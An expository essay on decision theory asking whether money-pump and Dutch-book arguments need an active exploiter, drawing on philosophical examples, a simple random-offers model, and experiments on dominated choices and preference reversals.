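# Does a money pump need an active exploiter?

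## What has to happen for a money pump to take someone's money?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. Philosophers and economists use the idea to argue that preferences ought to be consistent, because a person with circular preferences would agree to every trade in such a series and lose money for no gain. In most versions of the argument, another party offers the trades and keeps the money. Whether anyone loses money this way without such a party is a separate question, which matters when people use money pumps to predict what agents will do.

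### Preferences, cycles and sure losses

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), an early attempt to state formal conditions on rational preference, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes lean towards treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over some period, and particular choices as evidence of it. Their first condition is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z. Preferences that violate transitivity or a similar consistency condition are incoherent. No single ranking or utility function (which assigns higher numbers to better options) can reproduce them.

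The simplest kind of incoherence is a cycle of preferences, and sensible habits can produce one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In each of those pairs she prefers the cup with less sugar, to limit her intake. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Someone who compares options on three criteria, and prefers whichever option wins on at least two, can also end up with cyclic preferences.

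The counterpart of a money pump for degrees of belief is a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. The philosopher Skyrms, in *Coherence*, imagines a bookie who deals in contracts on a horse race, each paying a pound of gold. He values the contracts on Stewball and Molly at one ounce each, and a contract that pays if either horse wins at four ounces. A customer buys the two single contracts for two ounces and sells the bookie the combined contract for four. The customer keeps the two-ounce difference whatever happens. If either horse wins, the pound he collects covers the pound he owes, and if neither wins, nobody owes anything.

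The general result covers any betting odds that break the axioms of probability. Suppose two propositions, H₁ and H₂, cannot both be true, and let Q(H) be the price at which the agent will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if H is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that whenever Q(H₁ or H₂) differs from Q(H₁) + Q(H₂), someone can combine bets at the agent's own prices so that the agent loses the difference whatever happens.

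### A pump with three pieces of fruit

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and $10, and would pay a little over a dollar for any of these improvements. A trader who owns a quince and a pear offers swaps at $1 each.

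| Trade | Agent's fruit | Agent's cash | Trader's fruit | Trader's takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | $10 | quince, pear | $0 |
| Apple for quince | quince | $9 | apple, pear | $1 |
| Quince for pear | pear | $8 | apple, quince | $2 |
| Pear for apple | apple | $7 | quince, pear | $3 |

The agent has made three swaps, each an improvement by its own preferences, and now has the apple it started with and $3 less. The trader has his original stock back and can begin again. After three rounds the agent has $1 left, which it spends on the tenth swap.

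The fee can be smaller than a dollar, but it can't be zero. Gustafsson therefore assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y does so by some margin, and so would make at least a tiny payment to get X. The payment need not be money. The agent only has to end up with something worse in a respect it cares about and no better in any other, which decision theorists call a dominated choice. Someone who does not care about money loses nothing he values by handing it over. The margin also limits what the trader can earn. If the agent would pay only a hundredth of a cent for each improvement, its preferences are still cyclic, but running the pump may cost more than it brings in.

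### What the trader needs

The table leaves out most of the trader's work. He first has to detect the cycle, and choices are imperfect evidence of one. Davidson and colleagues point out that a man who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a may have changed his mind along the way, so that his preferences were not cyclic at any one moment. If the trader mistakes a change of mind for a cycle, the agent will eventually decline a swap. Incoherent beliefs can be even harder to detect. Kennedy and Chihara, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, note that making book against someone may require the bookmaker to know a very complicated logical truth.

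He also has to design the trades. If he offers the pear first, the agent refuses because it prefers the apple it already has. The swaps have to follow the cycle so that each one gives the agent something it prefers to what it holds, and each fee has to be less than that swap is worth to the agent.

The trader also needs capital, because he must be able to deliver what he offers. In the fruit example he needs two pieces of fruit, and he always has two, though the combination changes. Skyrms gives his customer two ounces of gold, and adds that if the customer lacks them, a banker might lend them to him on the strength of his prospects. After one round the customer has four ounces and can buy twice as many contracts. Capital seems the easiest requirement to meet in these examples because the profit is certain and the banker can presumably see that it is. A trader who might be wrong about the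 agent's preferences, or who might lose contact with the agent halfway through the round, has a weaker case for a loan.

Finally, the trader needs repeated access to the agent. A single swap does the agent no harm that it would recognise, because it prefers the quince to the apple and the dollar it gives up. A trader who deals with it only once makes an ordinary sale at a modest mark-up. The loss appears only when later swaps return the agent to the apple it started with, and it has less money than before.

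An active exploiter is a party that detects an agent's incoherence and deliberately trades on it. Besides detecting the incoherence, it has to design the trades, have the capital to make them, and have repeated access to the agent. The agent also has to keep accepting the trades, and formal versions of the argument often stipulate that it will. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, a paper in *Philosophical Topics*, describes an ideal betting scenario in which the agent announces its odds and commits itself to take bets at those odds for stakes of any size. The announcement exposes the incoherence, and the commitment rules out refusal. Outside such a scenario, an agent that foresees the whole sequence may refuse part of it. For instance, it may buy the quince for a dollar and then stop, because it can see where the remaining swaps lead. One reply, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, is a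 rearranged pump in which the agent pays at the first offer just to keep its apple, because it predicts that it would end up with the pear if it declined.

### The exploiter in the classic stories

The exploiter entered the literature in "Truth and Probability", which the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Ramsey argued that if a person's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on the precise form in which someone put the options to him, which would be absurd. He added that a "cunning better" (bettor) could make a book against such a person, who would lose whatever happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made the remark only in passing, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what he meant to show by it.

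The first pump story for preferences appeared in 1955. Davidson and colleagues, who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, describe a cynical department head who offers a Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salary gap is small, so he prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant. But the gap between full and assistant professor is large enough to outweigh prestige, so he prefers assistant professor to full. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate professor for $25, and then to full professor for another $25. As Mr. S. starts to leave, the department head remembers that Mr. S. prefers assistant professor to full professor, and offers to arrange that move too.

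Just before this scene, the paper gives an argument that involves no exploiter. It holds that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that the scene with the department head was meant to show more than this. His own book opens with a fuller version of the scene, in which a dean who has heard about the candidate's preferences swaps contracts with him three times, charging $20 each time. The candidate ends up with his original contract and has lost $60.

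All four conditions hold in the dean's office because the author wrote the story that way. An informant has told the dean about the candidate's preferences, the dean offers the contracts in the right order, issuing them costs him nothing, and the candidate has nobody else to bargain with. This is fine if the story only has to describe something possible, but it makes the story very weak evidence about what happens to people with cyclic preferences.

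### Two uses of the argument

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to show that incoherent preferences are irrational. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one showing that otherwise rational agents who violate some requirement would, "in some possible situation", pay to keep something they could have kept for free, even though they knew the whole series of choices from the outset. One possible situation is enough, so no real exploiter has to exist. The imagined exploiter may not rely on any knowledge of what will happen that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

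Skyrms defends the Dutch book argument along similar lines. He lists several critics, including Hilary Putnam and Clark Glymour, who object that a person is unlikely to meet a cunning enough bettor. He answers that the bettor was only a "dramatic device". The bookie's mistake is to put two different values on the same thing, since the contracts on Stewball and Molly together pay exactly what the combined contract pays. He is inconsistent whether or not anyone bets with him. Skyrms does not think the argument can rest on the threat of a loss instead, and he warns against using the cunning bettor to frighten people into obeying the laws of probability.

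Other writers use money pumps to predict that incoherent agents will actually lose things they value, and that the losses will change the agents, remove them or shape what comes after them. Any process with such an effect exerts coherence pressure. Whether a money pump needs an active exploiter is a question about this predictive use, where it matters a good deal who or what takes the money.

The formal results do not settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Dutch book theorem concerns what follows if the parties place and settle certain bets. An incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookie, may take steps to avoid one, or may decline to bet. It could even profit, since a bookie who took the opposite side of each bet would hand the agent a sure gain. Incoherent odds guarantee ruin only if we also assume that the agent has to bet and that its opponent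 is out to maximise his own winnings and makes no mistakes, which amounts to assuming an active exploiter whom the agent cannot avoid.

An agent that loses money to a money pump may still not change its preferences. AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold before the risk of exploitation leads an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect its own incoherence, which may be hard if the fault lies in a logical relation among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make fixing the problem a priority. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent. It could instead conclude that losing the money was good, since each exchange was good. Finally, it must be able to alter its preferences, though someone with power over it, such as its creators, could do this for it. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence,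 but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

The four conditions bear on the second item in that list, the realistic chance of loss, though they apply a little differently than in the philosophical argument. A real exploiter may know more than the victim, which Gustafsson doesn't allow, and this makes exploitation easier. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because perfectly consistent agents lose money to better-informed traders too. A loss supports the prediction only if the agent's incoherence caused it.

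The strongest version of the claim that money pumps need an active exploiter is that incoherent preferences make an agent lose money only when some party detects them, works out the trades, can fund them, and can reach the agent often enough to take it through the full cycle of trades. On this view, few parties can do all of that, and where none is present the agent can keep its cyclic preferences indefinitely without losing money.

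Sceptics make this objection most strongly about a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, and ask who would exploit it. Most money pumps and Dutch books look contrived and seem unlikely to arise without an adversary, so it is unclear where the pressure to avoid them would come from. Financial markets might supply some, but a system that learned to avoid exploitation there could leave its other preferences unchanged. Coherence also requires an agent with cyclic preferences to give up at least one preference in the cycle. If the agent cares about those preferences, it may reasonably keep them and accept a small risk of meeting an exploiter.

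A money pump does not need an active exploiter if ordinary prices, available to everyone and not set to exploit anyone, can lead an agent through the same cycle of trades, or if training can penalise wasteful choices without a trader being involved.

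## Can an incoherent agent lose when nobody is trying to exploit it?

An agent with cyclic preferences can waste time and money on ordinary travel. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on how self-modifying AI systems would behave, describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. He drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, using up time and energy. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky's introduction to expected utility, credits the example to Omohundro but replaces Palo Alto with San Jose and has the traveller waste a lot of time in taxis. In the version in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, he wastes a lot of money.

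Nobody exploits Omohundro's driver. Omohundro calls the cycle a vulnerability, which he defines as "something that burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". By this definition, it doesn't matter whether anyone else gets the resources.

In the taxi version, the driver does collect the money, but he meets hardly any of the four conditions for an active exploiter. He does not know the traveller's preferences and has no reason to ask about them. He does not plan the route, because the traveller names each destination. He needs a car, but he would own one anyway to carry his other passengers. He does not need repeated access to the traveller, since a different driver can take each leg. The fare is a standing offer, which is a price or option open to everyone and not designed around any one agent's preferences.

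Yudkowsky's essay also describes a money pump with pizza toppings. It works like the one with fruit, except that only the first of the three swaps has a fee, which is a penny. That fee makes the full cycle a loss, but someone still has to make the offers in the right order, whereas the taxi passenger chooses the order of his trips himself.

### How fast random offers take money

People are usually not offered exactly what they want next. A simple model, not taken from published work, shows how much difference this makes.

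There are n goods. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it prefers each of these three to all the other goods. In each round, one of the n goods is drawn uniformly at random, and the agent can trade the good it holds plus $1 for it. The agent values any improvement at more than $1 and judges each offer without considering later ones. It starts with A, B or C.

Whichever of the three goods the agent holds, it would pay to get exactly one good. If it holds A, for example, it would pay for C. The good it would pay for comes up with probability 1/n each round, so the agent loses $1/n a round on average. The rate never falls, because after every swap there is again one good the agent would pay for. An exploiter who picks the offers would offer that good every time and take $1 a round.

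An agent with a strict transitive ranking of the n goods also pays for swaps, but each swap moves it up the ranking, so it can make at most n−1 swaps. After that it holds its favourite good and refuses any further swap.

| | n = 3 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic agent, random offers: average loss per round | 33 cents | 1 cent |
| Cyclic agent, random offers: average loss over 1,000 rounds | $333 | $10 |
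| Cyclic agent, exploiter picks the offers: loss over 1,000 rounds | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transitive agent: the most it can ever pay | $2 | $99 |

The transitive agent ends up with a better good than it started with. It also usually pays much less than the maximum, because a random improvement tends to skip several places in the ranking. Starting from the worst of 100 goods, it makes about five swaps on average to reach the best. The cyclic agent gets no lasting improvement for its money, and it keeps paying for as long as the offers continue.

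In principle, then, a money pump can run without an exploiter, but in practice the speed matters a good deal. Suppose there are 100 goods and the agent gets one random offer a day. The cyclic agent then loses about $3.65 a year and takes 300 days on average to get back to the good it started with. An exploiter would take it around the cycle in three days and collect $365 a year. With n goods, an exploiter makes the pump n times faster by always offering the good the agent will pay for, which random offers include only occasionally. This advantage is modest with three goods, but with 100, an agent without an exploiter may never notice its losses and would have little reason to change its preferences over such a small sum.

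The exploiter can also adjust the fee. If the agent would pay only 60 cents for an improvement, it refuses every swap at $1 and loses nothing in the random environment, but an exploiter who knows this can charge 59 cents. An agent loses money to standing offers only if their price happens to be above zero and below what it would pay. A traveller with weak preferences therefore loses nothing when fares are high, because he refuses to pay them. If travel were free, he could go round in circles and lose only time.

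The model also assumes that the offers stay open, so that an agent can buy back what it gave up. This is roughly true of shares, groceries and taxi rides, but much less true of jobs and houses. Someone who sells a house and regrets it usually can't get it back the next month for a small fee, so they can't complete the cycle. Finally, the agent has to keep the same preferences until the cycle is complete. With 100 goods and one offer a day, it would have to keep all three preferences for most of a year.

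An agent that thinks ahead could do better than the one in the model, because it could see where the swaps lead and stop. Gustafsson's rearranged pump, which works on agents that look ahead, relies on a fixed order of offers that the agent knows from the start. Neither a random draw nor a taxi rank has such an order, so foresight should protect an agent better here than it does against an exploiter.

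### Choosing from all three at once

The agent in the model sees one good at a time, but a traveller at a taxi rank can go to any of the cities. Suppose he is in Berkeley and, as in Yudkowsky's essay, prefers San Jose to Berkeley, San Francisco to San Jose, and Berkeley to San Francisco. If he compares each destination only with the place where he is, he takes a taxi to San Jose and goes round the cycle as fast as any exploiter could take him. If he also compares the destinations with each other, his preferences do not determine where he should go.

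In a 2013 article, Gustafsson gave an argument against cyclic preferences that needs no exploiter. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) sets out the argument and criticises it. In the one-shot version, the agent must choose one of A, B and C, with no swaps or fees. Whichever it takes, it prefers another. Davidson and colleagues had made much the same point about Mr. S., before the part of their example where the department head charges him. According to this argument, the agent's real fault is that its preferences don't determine a choice, and its openness to exploitation is a symptom of that.

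Levy compares this with a remark by the philosopher David Lewis about Dutch books. Lewis observed that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. Like Skyrms, Lewis thought the real fault was valuing the same transaction in two ways.

The one-shot argument assumes that the agent's preferences between pairs of options still hold when it chooses among all three. Levy denies that they have to. Gustafsson had replied to a similar worry by stipulating that the agent must choose something, and adding that whatever it chooses, it will prefer something else. Levy answers that requiring the agent to choose does not show what it prefers when all three options are available.

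Levy's main example comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would seem cowardly, so his preferences between pairs form a cycle. When all three options are available, however, he may happily go to Rome, because choosing Rome over the mountains looks cultured and not cowardly. Levy thinks choices very often depend on the alternatives in this way. The one-shot argument forbids such choices, because it relies on the rule that someone who picks one option over another on some occasion may never pick the second while the first is available.

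A defender of the argument can say that Maurice's preferences aren't cyclic, because staying at home when he could climb and staying at home when he could see Rome are different options for him. Levy accepts that this may be right about Maurice, but follows Broome in holding that it can't be right about everyone. If splitting an option in two could remove any apparent cycle, the ban on cycles would be empty, because nobody could violate it. So there must be agents who have no good reason to treat the two versions of an option differently, and whose preferences really are cyclic. Levy claims that even these agents may prefer one option when choosing from all three. They could also pick at random or follow some other rule.

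The last part of Levy's case is less convincing than the example of Maurice. Maurice can explain why his choice from three options differs from his choices between two. The other agents can't, and a critic could reasonably say that a choice from three that has nothing to do with the agent's choices between two is as arbitrary as the cycle. But that objection is about rationality. The one-shot version gives little reason to predict a loss, because it removes the fees along with the exploiter. The agent keeps the option it takes, and although it may wish it had another, it has as much money as before.

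On this argument, an exploiter may have another advantage over a standing offer, because it can hide options from the agent. If all three holidays stay open to Maurice, he goes to Rome and stays there. To make him pay to change his plan, someone would have to hide the mountains and offer him only Rome or home. A taxi rank leaves every option in view, and whether the agent then keeps switching or settles depends on how it chooses from the full set.

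### Is the traveller paying for journeys?

Someone might keep travelling around three cities because he wants to. *consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, answers the taxi example with a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person constantly spends time and money travelling between them, and it makes perfect sense. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay written in response to Gustafsson's book, similarly suggests that the traveller may want a "trajectory between cities", not a location. *a confusion about preference orderings* discusses an agent that is content to cycle through A, B and C forever. Such an agent may like that strange history of the world, and its preferences among whole histories may contain no cycle.

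If any of these descriptions is true of the traveller, the fares are not a loss. He is paying for something he wants, as people do when they go to the theatre and come home with less money.

Some further offers would distinguish the commuter and the lover of journeys from the traveller in the original example. The commuter's preferences depend on the day, so on a Saturday she would refuse a ride to her office, however cheap. The lover of journeys would pay for a taxi that drove round all three cities without stopping and brought him home. The traveller with cyclic preferences among cities would not buy that ride, because it would cost money and leave him where he started, but he would pay for each leg separately, on any day of the week.

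*consistencies as meta preferences* doubts that behaviour alone could ever show that someone's preferences are incoherent. It gives the example of a person whose favourite film depends on his mood. He might like more control over his moods, but he would not want to lose them, so it would be a mistake to count every change in his taste as an error. According to the post, an observer needs to know the person's meta-preferences, which are his preferences about what to prefer. This makes cyclic preferences harder to identify, but it does not rule them out. Broome's warning applies here too. If we may always say that the agent wanted the whole journey, no behaviour could count as incoherent, and the claim that incoherent agents lose money could not be true or false of anyone.

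*On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that a scheme works only if it divides up the options in the same way as the agent's own values do. This is a greater difficulty for an exploiter than for a taxi driver. An exploiter who misreads what a traveller wants may find that the traveller stays in the second city. The driver has no such plan, so he doesn't need to know what his passengers want. Only an observer needs to know that, to judge whether the fares were a loss.

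### Losses that can be counted

It is easier to show that an agent has wasted something if the agent cares about a quantity. In Yudkowsky's essay, a hypothetical hospital administrator, Robert, cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left. His choices put no consistent price on a life, and people die as a result, though nobody profits from his mistake. The loss comes from a single set of spending decisions, so he doesn't need to go through a cycle of trades to incur it.

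The essay also describes a trader, Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. This sequence of trades is dominated, since she would have kept all eight apples and the orange by not trading. Each trade could have been with a different stallholder. None of them would need to know about the others, and none would have taken her through a complete cycle.

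Real people seldom care about only one quantity. Money comes closest, and *consistencies as meta preferences* suggests that this is why so many experiments on inconsistent preferences use it. The experimenters assume that one pound is as good as another, which is true for most people, though perhaps not for a coin collector. With money, we can often tell that someone has made a dominated choice without knowing much else about what they want.

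It can be hard to tell whether an agent's loss comes from incoherent preferences, because an agent with perfectly coherent preferences can also lose a great deal by acting on a false belief. Omohundro describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, and came back to do so every day for a month. He treats this as a vulnerability in the bird's preferences. But he also says that the bird thought the reflection was a competitor, and a bird that consistently wants to drive rivals away would do the same if it made that mistake. People who lose money to prices that nobody set to exploit them may also be acting on false beliefs rather than incoherent preferences.

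### Investors, employees and gamblers

The stock market is the closest well-documented parallel to the taxi rank. Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, used the complete trading records of the Taiwanese market from 1995 to 1999 and found that trading reduced individual investors' aggregate annual return by 3.8 percentage points, a loss equal to about 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Transaction taxes made up 34% of the loss and brokers' commissions 32%. Another 27% came from buying shares that did worse than the ones sold, and the remaining 7% came from moving in and out of the market at bad times.

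Taxes and commissions therefore took about 2.5 of the 3.8 points. Everyone who trades pays these charges, and neither the tax office nor the broker needs to know anything about a customer's preferences to collect them. The trading losses are a little different because someone on the other side of the trade gains. Institutions did make money from trading over the same period, but an institution can profit by knowing more about the shares, without detecting a cycle in anyone's preferences.

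Mistaken beliefs are a more likely cause of most of these losses than incoherent preferences. An investor who only wants to be richer, but changes his mind every week about which share will rise, pays commission and tax each time he switches. After a few months he may own the shares he began with. His preferences may never have been cyclic, since being too confident in each new opinion is enough to produce these trades. Some investors may also enjoy trading, which brings back the objection about journeys. The records of what people bought and sold, and at what price, show that people who keep switching can lose a lot of money to standing charges. They do not show that incoherent preferences made them switch.

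Enjoyment is a much less likely explanation for people's choice of health insurance. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm, who chose from a long menu of plans that differed only in their premiums and in how much of any medical bill the employee paid. The firm's prices made nearly every plan with a low deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to pay) worse than an otherwise identical plan with a high one. As an invented example, suppose a plan with a $500 lower deductible costs $600 more in premiums. An employee who stays well is $600 worse off with that plan, and one who falls seriously ill is still $100 worse off.

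A majority of the employees chose dominated plans. Their excess spending came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose, and low-income employees were more likely to choose a dominated plan. Neither beliefs about their own health nor ordinary risk aversion could justify the choice, because the dominated plan cost more whatever happened. Most employees also did not switch to a better plan the following year. The losses did not require repeated access to the employees, because a single bad choice kept costing them money until they changed it, without anyone returning with a new offer.

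The cause again seems to be a mistake about the facts. Bhargava and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with hypothetical plan choices and concluded that people chose dominated plans mainly because they did not understand how the insurance worked, not because the menu was long or because they made an informed choice to avoid deductibles. An employee who believes that a low deductible saves her money may have consistent preferences and be wrong about which plan satisfies them. The study is therefore weak evidence about cyclic preferences, but strong evidence that people can lose money on a fixed menu year after year with no one trading against them individually. It also covers only one employer's menu, and contracts that sellers design around their customers' mistakes are a separate case.

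In an experiment with gambles, researchers can rule out false beliefs about the odds by stating the odds. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to make two decisions and to look at both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people chose the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second, and 73% made both of these choices.

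Together, the sure gain and the risky loss give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options that most people rejected together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that narrow bracketing, the habit of making each decision without regard to the others, leads almost anyone into a dominated choice for some pair of simple gambles. The exceptions are people whose attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much money they already have. They also ran a version of the original problem in the laboratory with smaller stakes and real money, and 28% of the participants still chose the dominated combination.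 They found many dominated choices in a survey of the general US population as well.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which incoherent preference causes the loss. The participants knew the odds and the amounts, and no single ranking of the final sums that puts more money above less could produce the pair of choices many of them made. Some may have failed to do the addition, and people choose correctly when someone does it for them, which suggests that the incoherence is easy to fix. The incoherence also wasn't a cycle, and the loss in the original version was a single $10.

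The proof also shows only that some pair of gambles will catch a given person, not how often such a pair turns up in ordinary life. If such pairs are rare, a narrow bracketer is in much the same position as the cyclic agent in a world of a hundred goods, and loses little unless somebody looks for the right pair. Tversky and Kahneman did look for one, but they had to do so only once, because they found two decisions that most people get wrong and could put them to everyone without knowing anything about them individually.

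## What changes when an experimenter acts as the exploiter?

Tversky and Kahneman found a pair of decisions in which most people choose a bad combination, but they did not try to profit from the mistake. A related inconsistency is preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one he rejected. In some experiments, the experimenter has used this to take the subject's money. In others, subjects have repeatedly bought or sold the same kinds of gamble in auctions, and nobody has tried to profit from their inconsistency. Comparing the two groups of experiments is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether an exploiter matters.

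### How a reversal becomes a loss

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review of the research, describes a pair of bets that several experiments used. The safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4; otherwise it loses $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16; otherwise it loses $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people say they would rather play the safer bet, yet set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot.

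Suppose a subject has $7 and chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $3. An experimenter who holds him to his answers can make three trades with him.

| Trade | Subject's bet | Subject's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $7 |
| Subject buys the long shot for $5 | long shot | $2 |
| Subject swaps it for the safer bet | safer bet | $2 |
| Subject sells the safer bet for $3 | none | $5 |

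The subject ends up with no bet, just as he started, but with $2 less. The experimenter charges nothing for the swap, because his profit comes from the gap between the two prices. He can also exploit someone who makes the opposite mistake, by selling that person the safer bet and buying back the long shot.

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) first reported the effect in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their experiment with real payoffs, subjects chose the safer bet despite having priced the long shot higher in 32% of choices, and did the opposite in only 5%. They suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards too little. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit this result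 but confirmed it. When the bets were played for real money, subjects had priced the long shot higher in 70% of the cases where they chose the safer bet.

Preference reversals usually reflect a mismatch between people's prices and their choices, rather than a cycle of preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, whose 1990 experiment Braga describes, also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash between the prices they had given the two bets. Only 10% of the reversals they could classify in this way involved a true cycle of choices. In about two thirds, the subject chose the cash over the long shot, despite having priced the long shot higher than that sum. These people's choices were consistent with each other but not with their prices, so someone who only offered them choices would have found no cycle to exploit. The trader in the table needs the subject to give both prices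 and choices, and to stand by both.

Without such a trader, a reversal in the laboratory costs very little. Harrison, another economist Braga discusses, estimated that an inconsistent answer in an ordinary experiment costs the subject about 12 cents if the experimenter plays that task for real. The subject loses only if a random offer falls in the range where his stated price leads him to refuse money he would rather have had. Braga objects that nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a subject, and gives an example in which the true cost is four times the calculated one. Even four times Harrison's estimate would be under 50 cents, while the trades in the table cost the subject $2.

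### When the experimenter runs the trades

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, asked each subject to choose between the bets in six pairs and to set a price on each bet. In one version of the experiment, the experimenter then ran the money pump once for every pair on which the subject had reversed, using real money from a $7 stake. Subjects did not know about the pump beforehand, but they knew that the experimenter could make any transaction their answers allowed. They then repeated the whole procedure. Other subjects did the same tasks twice with no pump.

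| | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Without the pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Braga concludes from these figures that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The subjects who faced the pump began with more reversals than the others and ended with about as many, so they may have improved partly because their first run was unusually bad. The average price gap also fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, $1.50 with the pump and $1.38 without it.

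Multiplying the number of reversals by the price gap gives a rough estimate of how much an exploiter could take from an average subject. With the pump, this estimate fell from $7.91 to $2.83, or by 64%. Without it, repeating the tasks alone lowered the estimate from $9.05 to $5.73, or by 37%. The subjects in the second run knew that the experimenter might trade against them again, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have stayed more consistent once he had gone.

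Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, got a much larger effect with a harsher procedure. Their 83 subjects saw three pairs of bets, one after another. If a subject reversed, the experimenter ran the trades for real money and presented the same pair again, repeating this until the subject's prices agreed with his choice. Twenty-nine subjects (35%) reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of only 1.7 rounds of trades. Sixteen (19%) reversed on the second pair and seven (8%) on the third.

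The third pair of bets gives the best evidence that losing money taught the subjects something. By then the experimenter had exploited 40 of them at least once, and only one of these reversed on this pair, compared with six of the 43 he had never exploited. If nobody had learned anything, the 43 should have reversed less often, because they had been consistent on both earlier pairs. The numbers are small, but the lesson seems to have carried over from one pair of bets to another.

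However, the subjects never played any of the bets. Their answers mattered only because inconsistent ones cost them money, so any set of consistent answers was as good as any other. A subject who disliked gambling and one who loved it could both have protected themselves by pricing whichever bet they had chosen a little higher. Braga therefore doubts that we can learn much from the experiment about how markets affect people's preferences.

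In Chu and Chu's experiment, the same exploiter was also present for every pair of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the correction carried over to decisions that nobody was exploiting, even hypothetical choices about environmental lotteries, in which the prize might be seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects stopped reversing their preferences mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot, while their choices between the bets changed less.

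Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren produced the same effects by teaching subjects about money pumps with hypothetical examples, so that nobody lost any money. A warning therefore seems to have much of the effect of real exploitation. Loomes and colleagues add that these subjects, and those who really lost money, also tended afterwards to put lower prices on unlikely prizes outside the paired bets. They may have learned that they were overpricing long shots, which is useful but narrower than a habit of consistency.

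### Repeated markets with no exploiter

*The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993) reports auctions in which subjects sold bets in groups of five. Each subject wrote down the lowest price he would accept. The experimenter bought the bet from whoever asked the least, paying the second-lowest price asked, and the other four played theirs. The group did this five times in a row for each bet in a pair, and then each subject chose between the two. Among subjects playing for real money, 29 of the 60 choices (48%) conflicted with the prices from the first auction, and 18 (30%) conflicted with the prices from the fifth. Reversals thus became less common although nobody had exploited anyone.

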